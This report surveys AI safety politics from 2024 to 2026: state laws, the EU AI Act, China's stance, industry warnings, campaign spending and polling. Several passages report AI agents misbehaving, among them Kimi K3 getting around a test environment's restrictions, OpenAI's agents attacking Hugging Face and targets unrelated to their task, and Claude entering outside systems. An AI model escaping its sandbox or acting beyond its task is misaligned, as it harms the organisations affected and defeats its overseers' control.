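### California's first attempt

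In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or poorly supervised AI. Outside auditors would have checked the developers' work every year. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that companies would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled.

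Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, supported the bill, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. They argued that companies had already promised to test their models, so the bill would only hold them to it. Opponents included most of the large developers, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House. They said that the science of testing was too immature, that the matter belonged to Congress, and that a developer who published a model's weights could become liable for what other people did with it.

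Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought regulating only the largest models would give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used for anything risky. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI could do.

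His point about size has some merit. If methods become three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today will need about a ninth as many in two years and fall below the threshold. That is a reason to update the threshold, not to leave the models above it unregulated. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required companies to have, publish and follow a safety policy. That understates the bill, which could also have stopped a model's release.

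Newsom's demand for a trajectory analysis is odder. Such an analysis would be a better forecast, but he also asked for evidence of "demonstrable risks", and nobody can demonstrate a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

Newsom asked a group of academics co-led by Li to advise him. In June 2025 they recommended that companies disclose their safety practices and that the state protect employees who report dangers. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on this advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

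SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations that Newsom had criticised. Its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, follow it and report serious incidents. The later Great American AI Act defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

SB 53's definition sounds as grave as the one in SB 1047, but it has weaker legal consequences. SB 1047 would have required developers to predict whether a model might cause a disaster, and to withhold it if the risk was unreasonable. Under SB 53, they have to explain how they make such predictions, and can release the model as long as their own plan allows it.

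New York also moved from a stricter proposal to a weaker law, but within a single bill. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on unreasonably risky model releases. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a weaker bill, and in mid-December the Center for AI Safety thought she might veto the act. She signed it later that month, after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law.

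| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of computing power for training | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Illinois then went a little further with SB 315, which thezvi describes as a variation on the other two laws with outside audits added. The first audits will take place in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). The auditors will check only whether a company follows its own plan, according to Transformer, so a company with a weak plan could pass every year.

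None of these laws contains a date by which AI will become dangerous or a probability that it will. Only the threshold resembles a model, and it rests on the same assumption as the one in Biden's order.

The narrower laws probably passed because they required little of the companies. Sixteen AI developers had promised in 2024 to publish safety plans, and most of the big American ones had done so before SB 53 made it compulsory. The revenue limit also removed the complaint that the law would crush start-ups. The incidents of 2026 can't explain why the laws passed, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law before Anthropic announced Mythos, and the Illinois legislature approved SB 315 in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

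Congress helped the case for state laws by not passing a federal one. Newsom had written in his veto message that a California-only law might be justified if there was no federal law. New York and Illinois both went ahead after President Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws. The Center for AI Safety was therefore too pessimistic in December 2025, when it judged that a year of ambitious state bills had mainly produced vetoes, diluted laws and stronger opposition from industry and the White House.

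### Britain and the AI summits

In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration stating that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak also founded the AI Safety Institute to test such models. He saw no sense in writing laws for something the government did not yet understand, so the institute depended on companies' voluntary cooperation.

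The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the sixteen companies' promises. France hosted the third in February 2025, called it an "action summit" and used it to attract investment. Vice President Vance attacked safety rules there, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. British officials complained that the text was vague about global governance and said too little about national security.

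A few days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. Critics saw the change as an attempt to please Washington, which is plausible, but the institute kept working on the risk of losing control of AI and launched a £15 million fund for research on it in July 2025. The new name may even have protected the institute, because few politicians object to security tests such as checking whether a model can hack a power station.

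The Labour government promised in 2024 to introduce binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but had published no bill by early 2026. In late 2026 testing was still Britain's main contribution. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of one of the institute's test environments, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Results like this give ministers evidence that doesn't rely on forecasts or companies' claims, but no power to stop a release.

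### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, meant to give governments a common account of what scientists know. Bengio chairs it, and about thirty countries, including China, nominated experts to advise on it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

People often compare the International AI Safety Report to the reports of the UN's climate panel. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, whereas Bengio and his co-authors decide what goes into theirs. This lets them publish quickly and prevents diplomats from deleting awkward findings, but it also means that no government has committed itself to the conclusions.

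Bengio's team describes where experts disagree but recommends no policies. In 2025 it set out what it called an evidence dilemma, in which governments that act early may impose useless rules and those that wait for proof may act too late. How much proof to ask for depends on what a rule costs compared with the harm it would prevent. If a rule would fully prevent a disaster fifty times as costly as the rule, it is worthwhile when the chance of the disaster is above 2%. If the disaster would be only twice as costly as the rule, the chance has to be above 50%. Publishing a safety plan costs little, so weak evidence can justify it. A long pause needs much stronger evidence, which may be why governments that accept the warnings have stopped at disclosure.

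Governments have made little direct use of the report. Its full editions came out just before the summits in Paris and New Delhi, neither of which produced binding rules. *TIME* reported that the United States, which had backed the 2025 edition, did not back the next one. In 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to create its own scientific panel. The report has had its clearest influence through Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI developers. In June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed him to a 60-member scientific panel that supports enforcement of its AI law, as Transformer noted.

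### How the EU treats systemic risk

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that could spread widely and seriously affect health, safety or society. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

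The EU's voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details of its AI Act and names loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next level of danger, and the estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. None of the US state laws requires such estimates. The code makes forecasts by the companies themselves a routine part of regulation.

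The EU's AI Act has been under pressure almost since it passed. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year delay, and in November the Commission proposed postponing the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, by up to 16 months. Those rules deal with ordinary, well-documented harms. The duties on the most capable models, which deal with catastrophe and rest far more on prediction, began on schedule. The likely reason is again cost, since thousands of European businesses use AI for hiring or credit, but only a handful of companies, mostly American, train models large enough to fall under Article 55.

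### Von der Leyen's speech

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said AI might approach human reasoning in 2026 instead of around 2050. When researchers asked for the evidence, the Commission cited statements by AI executives, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

On September 16, 2026, Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that it was time to "pace the frontier", a phrase Amodei had used in an essay four days earlier. She described models that would allow hacking on an unprecedented scale, models that help build better versions of themselves, and agents that had escaped from test environments. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), her remedies were partnerships with countries such as Britain and Canada, and a meeting with the leading AI companies, for which she gave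 no date.

Von der Leyen's main argument was that if the people building the technology are clear about the danger, governments should be too. It is reasonable to give weight to insiders' warnings, since executives rarely ask to delay their own products. But Amodei also wanted to preserve his company's lead over China, and von der Leyen did not say what the Commission's own experts thought. She also had less to lose from a slowdown than Trump did. In the same speech, she said that Europe did not need to develop the most advanced AI to gain the most from it.

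*What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes several critics of her speech. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken, a campaigner against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails while the Commission was helping industry to loosen the EU's digital rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed her directness but asked what Europe would do about a system that nobody could show to be under human control. She did not say in the speech, although the Commission had gained the power to fine developers six weeks earlier.

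### Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents that summer. Anthropic's Claude had entered the systems of three organisations because a testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly given it real internet access. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that the companies' replies arrived on November 24.

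In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was studying the replies. Fines could reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales.

The AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on sale creates a legal difficulty. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The companies can argue that the exemption also covers accidents during testing. The Commission has a decent case, because Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, and the exemption doesn't cover testing in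 real-world conditions. A court may have to decide. Legislators wrote these rules years before the incidents, based on predicted harms, so the Commission had a law to apply when some of those harms occurred.

### China's rules and its reaction to Amodei

China's internet regulator first described a loss of control over AI in a safety framework in September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto. The regulator said it could not rule out that future AI would copy itself, acquire resources and compete with people for control. In the 2025 version, it added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence. A third version, issued on September 14, 2026, described AI as already showing a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). These frameworks are guidance, while China's binding rules on generative AI, in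 force since 2023, deal mainly with what chatbots may say and how providers register them.

On the day the third framework came out, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering". State newspapers used harsher language, with *China Daily* calling the American executives' appeals a "coordinated play", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The day after his first comment, Guo said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control (PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026)).

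The two statements are easier to reconcile in light of Amodei's essay, in which he asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China so that American companies would be able to slow down. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that official anger was overwhelmingly about the chip controls and hardly about the slowdown itself. Outside government they found mostly scepticism about Amodei's motives and whether a slowdown could work, though some influential policy advisers were interested in the idea. China's reaction in September is therefore poor evidence of how it would respond to a proposal that treated both countries alike.

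Some in China's AI industry feel less exposed to these risks. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, and said developers might need to speed up before they could experience them.

### The *Qiushi* essay

On November 16 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. In one passage, Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that this might threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

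Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post that collects reactions, mentions a more cautious reading, in which the essay gives the journal's own view and does not announce a change of policy. The essay contains no call to slow down.

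A third reading is that Beijing mainly fears for the Party. According to Vesti.bg, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had listed six risks from AI that September and put political security first, especially the danger that hostile foreign models would spread messages the Party can't control. This reading fits Chen's list better than the essay, which warns of harm to humanity. The two fears are also related, because a party that insists on controlling everything has its own reasons to worry about AI escaping human control.

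The rest of the essay suggests a diplomatic purpose as well. Qing Yuan writes far more about poor countries' lack of computing power, about export controls and about "small circles" that bypass the United Nations than about the warning, and promotes a new AI organisation that China has founded in Shanghai. The essay recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health, which would leave loss of control for later. But the warning was deliberate. When *Qiushi*'s website ran a shorter version on November 27, the editors cut all the recommendations and kept the warning.

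Legislation would be a stronger signal than an essay. According to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026), a foreign ministry official said in August that China was accelerating research on a broader AI law, and in November the country's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system. The government had previously put an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but then dropped it.

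Three days after the essay appeared, Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds hardly any detail.

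## How has the AI industry responded to warnings about its own products?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked another company, and a week later it endorsed a statement from AI employees about preparing to slow AI development. Its president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a super PAC that campaigns against most AI regulation. AI companies publish warnings about their own products, hold much of the evidence for those warnings and lobby over the rules that might follow. Oil and CFC producers also lobbied, but mostly played down the danger of their products.

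Critics suspect that the companies' warnings are marketing, or an attempt to get rules that burden rivals. Each motive would explain part of the record, but not why some insiders gave up money to speak or why the industry is so divided. By late 2026 the heads of most leading companies supported slowing down in principle, but no leading company had stopped building more capable models. Some of the largest investors were paying to defeat politicians who wanted regulation.

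### Altman and Musk before 2026

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, date or remedy, so it did not commit the signatories to any action.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators to create an agency to license powerful AI models. OpenAI later opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. In May 2025, Altman told a different Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing models would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

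Politics and competition explain Altman's wish for fewer rules better than evidence of danger does. Biden's officials had been looking for ways to regulate AI, whereas Trump had just cancelled Biden's order, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that it was close behind the American leaders. Evidence of danger can't explain his position, because AI had become much more capable over those two years.

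In September 2026 Altman changed position again, this time against the wishes of the White House. Singh's *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI called for mandatory outside oversight on September 9. Three days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026) quoted Altman calling it "unacceptable" to take a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade.

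Elon Musk's record is just as mixed. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and that same month he registered xAI, a company to build them. But in 2024 he supported SB 1047, which would have covered xAI.

### The employees' statement

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" such work. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

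News reports gave different numbers of signatories because people kept signing the letter. On the first evening, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list, which had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The next day thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gave 1,224. The total was 1,273 on July 30, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). By August 4 it had passed 1,300, the figure a New Jersey congressman used when he endorsed the letter (Gottheimer (2026), in *STATEMENT*).

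Almost half of the early signatures came from Anthropic. thezvi reproduces a count from the first evening, with staff totals taken from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff totals include people in jobs such as sales and law, so the share among researchers was probably higher. Few if any people at xAI signed.

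The headline of Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, goes further than the signatories did. They wanted the government to be able to slow AI development, but disagreed about whether it should ever do so. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a Google employee, Danny Sawyer, who thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. The careful wording let people with very different views sign together, so the number of signatories is weak evidence of support for slowing down now.

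### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training large models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a post on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

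The resignation post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, calls Coxon a whistleblower, but Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of hiding anything. He told her that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared it would under pressure. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped his colleagues justify going faster.

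Coxon's warning is therefore testimony about what people in the companies believe. Hubinger confirmed part of it in his reply, but his 10% was a personal estimate with no published calculation behind it. People who worry about AI are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, so alarm among its staff is weaker evidence than the same alarm among researchers in general. However, Anthropic's staff work with models that outsiders haven't seen.

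Another researcher, Joe Benton, had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Coxon. He wrote that many safety researchers he knew felt their companies were trapped in a race, because less conscientious people would replace any company that stopped (Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026)).

### Amodei's call to slow down

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective" and gone after targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet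 with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His forecast has dates, so people can begin to check it between March and September 2027. But he published no model for it, and companies could make it wrong by tightening their controls in response.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work permanently inside each company, with almost the same access as staff.
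- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments.

He also defended not having supported a pause in 2023. He argued that the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That argument is reasonable for technical research, but governments could have used a pause to train inspectors and negotiate with China, neither of which required a more powerful model.

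Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and promised to let evaluators in too (Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*). Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Musk's proposal would not have prevented the July attack, which began while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model.

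Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators. He also said that a handful of organisations must not control how the world governs AI, and that he wanted open-source models to thrive alongside closed ones (ANI's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella backs need for evaluators for AI systems* (2026)). Microsoft sells access to models from many developers, so it has a commercial interest in an open market, much as Anthropic has a commercial interest in staying ahead.

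In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Evaluators had started work at Anthropic by then. But Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". METR found that time horizons were still growing rapidly that month, though two months is too short for a slowdown to show up in the trend.

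### Are the warnings marketing?

People have accused AI developers of advertising through fear since at least 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because of possible misuse. It released the full model nine months later, and no obvious harm followed.

The timing of Amodei's essay revived the accusation. Anthropic was preparing its initial public offering (IPO). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was beating OpenAI and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. It planned to start marketing the shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that some reports put near $2 trillion (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Rules Out OpenAI IPO in 2026*, 2026). Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that "existential risk" was already Anthropic's marketing department.

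Coxon is the best evidence against this view. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares, so he gained nothing by raising its value. He kept shares in OpenAI but criticised it equally. He also said that executives tone down their fears for the press and express more alarm in private (Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*).

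Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 is limited evidence that the company responds to safety warnings. He said that the safety situation made it an "ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). But the *New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay. *Altman diz que IPO da OpenAI em 2026 seria "imprudente"* (Exame, 2026) adds that shares in Musk's SpaceX had plunged after an initial rise, and that markets had been unstable since. Safety may have been one of several reasons, or a respectable explanation for a decision OpenAI had mostly made.

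The July attack is also evidence against the marketing theory. A company that only wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to publicize that it had lost control of its agents, news that led to questions from the European Commission. The theory fits vague claims about future power much better than it fits reports of specific failures. Outsiders can also check such reports, whatever the company's motive for publishing them, as METR partly did at OpenAI.

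### Do the companies want rules that burden rivals?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself. He said this hurt start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company sells to start-ups and had supported exempting smaller companies from SB 53, California's transparency law.

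The record mostly supports Amodei on start-ups, because SB 53 puts its main duties on large developers such as Anthropic. Most large developers also opposed SB 1047, which is hard to explain if such laws protect them from competition.

The accusation is stronger when it concerns a slowdown. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI already dominated the frontier, so a slowdown might keep them there.

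Whether Amodei's plan would protect Anthropic's lead depends on how the limit works. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another. If a rule holds both to half their normal speed, the follower needs a year to reach the leader's present position, and by then the leader has moved on. But if evaluators must approve each new level of capability before anyone goes beyond it, the follower can catch up while the leader waits. Amodei has suggested both speed limits and waiting for evaluators, so it isn't yet clear which effect his plan would have.

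Amodei openly wants to hold back Chinese companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his proposals, including limits on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies and measures to stop them from copying American models. He cites national security, but the rules would also help Anthropic.

Sacks uses the companies' conflict of interest to argue for fewer rules. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and objects to letting the industry police itself. On this view, the conflict of interest is a reason for governments to write the rules themselves.

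### Can one company slow down alone?

Sacks answered the September appeals by telling the companies to "go ahead" without asking permission. According to WYSO, he wrote that he could not see what they saw in their labs, but would support a decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough.

He was right that no law stops a single company from slowing down. But companies do need permission to agree to slow down together, because competitors who jointly limit what they produce can break antitrust law. Amodei therefore wants the government to consider waivers.

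They also argue that one company slowing down by itself would achieve little, because its customers, staff and investors would move to a less careful rival. Whether that is true depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five companies has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster through its own carelessness. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one company stops and the others don't change, the risk falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, which is a worthwhile reduction. The July attack was an example of this kind of risk, since more caution at OpenAI alone could have prevented it. But if the main danger is that somebody will build an uncontrollable superintelligence, one company's withdrawal mostly changes who builds it.

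Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this problem by its usual name, the prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would rather race whatever the others do, so only an enforced rule can slow them all. But executives who sincerely believe that racing carries a 10% chance of killing everyone, including themselves, should prefer to slow down as long as their rivals do too. They would then need assurance that their rivals were slowing down, which inspectors inside each company could provide. Inspectors would be much less useful if some companies wanted to race regardless. xAI, for example, had raised $20 billion to speed up its work, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

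### AI money in the 2026 elections

Investors and companies opposed each other most openly in the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wanted light federal regulation, had $125 million from donors including Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News. Public First, a rival network that supported candidates who wanted stricter rules, had raised $80 million, half from Anthropic.

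| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |
| Success rate | 85% | 59% |

Two of Leading the Future's races, including a Senate race in Mississippi, were still undecided at that count, so its final total could be from 41 to 43.

These rates do not measure how much influence either group had. Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates had a 97% chance of winning without help and the other eight had a 50% chance, about 43 would be expected to win even if its advertisements changed no votes. If each of Public First's 17 candidates had a 50% chance without its help, there would still be a 31% chance of ten or more winning. The national swing to the Democrats also decided some of these races.

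The June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district looks like a better test, because the two sides fought directly over AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. With most of the votes counted, he lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%. But groups that favoured AI safety spent over $19 million supporting Bores, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to support Lasher, so spending on each side was about equal.

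Lasher had also started as the favourite, with the support of the governor and the district's retiring congressman. Bores's chance of winning on a prediction market rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. The attacks may have helped him by making him famous, or his allies' advertising may have helped him, but the two effects can't be separated using one election.

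Leading the Future may have cared more about frightening other candidates than about this seat. In 2024 Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry, spent more than $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry. But Leading the Future also lost support among its own donors because of the Bores campaign. After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

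Winning candidates don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take direction from the AI companies on either side. Public First, which is on the other side from Leading the Future, helped elect Scott Wiener, who already supported AI regulation and had written SB 53.

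Leading the Future also has the easier task in Washington. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so opponents of regulation need only 41 senators to block a bill.

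## What do voters believe about AI risk, and do warnings change their minds?

Most American adults think there is a real risk that AI will destroy humanity, and most want companies to slow down or meet stricter safety rules. But in September 2026 only about 1% named technology of any kind as the country's most important problem, and in November voters based their choices mainly on the economy and the state of democracy.

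The warnings of that September seem to have changed overall opinion very little. Americans had turned against AI during the previous year, and when one pollster repeated a question from March, the answers were almost the same. In experiments, people who read about AI catastrophes become more worried about them, but the main experiments don't show whether a warning's effect depends on its coming from a model.

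### Three ways to ask about extinction

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on September 13–15, 2026, just after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk that it would, and 26% saw a moderate risk. Most headlines reported the total of 63%. That total was 61% among people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and 72% among those who had voted for Kamala Harris.

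Other pollsters have asked about extinction in different words. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a national poll of adults.

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *The Argument*, 3,008 voters, May 29–June 3 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
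| Politico, 2,064 adults, September 13–15 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, published September 30 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

One person could honestly give all three kinds of answer. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would not call it likely, but might call it a moderate risk and be very concerned about it. Of the three figures, the 27% is therefore the best measure of how many people expect a catastrophe, and the 73% of how many find the idea worrying.

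These pollsters' phrases don't correspond to fixed probabilities. A "moderate" risk might mean 2% to one person and 40% to another, so the answers can't be compared with Joseph Carlsmith's 5% or with the estimate of more than 10% from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. The 63% also depends on the cutoff, and would have been 37% if only people who saw at least a significant risk had been counted.

Public First asked the same questions of more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to Irtafax, between 55% and 65% of people in each of the six countries, including the United States, saw at least a moderate risk. On average, 12% thought humanity would almost certainly be destroyed. The American figure was 17%, so the other five countries must have averaged about 11%.

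Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. In Britain and Canada, 53% would accept falling behind other countries in AI for the sake of safety, according to Digi24's Romanian report *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Almost half of Trump's voters thought the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Opinion in Europe and Canada mostly did not follow party lines.

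### Why 48% in one poll and 68% in another supported a pause

In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue. A few days earlier, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress had asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's proposed bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

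The September warnings can't explain why the Data for Progress figure was higher. Data for Progress published its results on September 9, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and three days before Amodei's essay. If the warnings had raised support, the later poll should have found more support.

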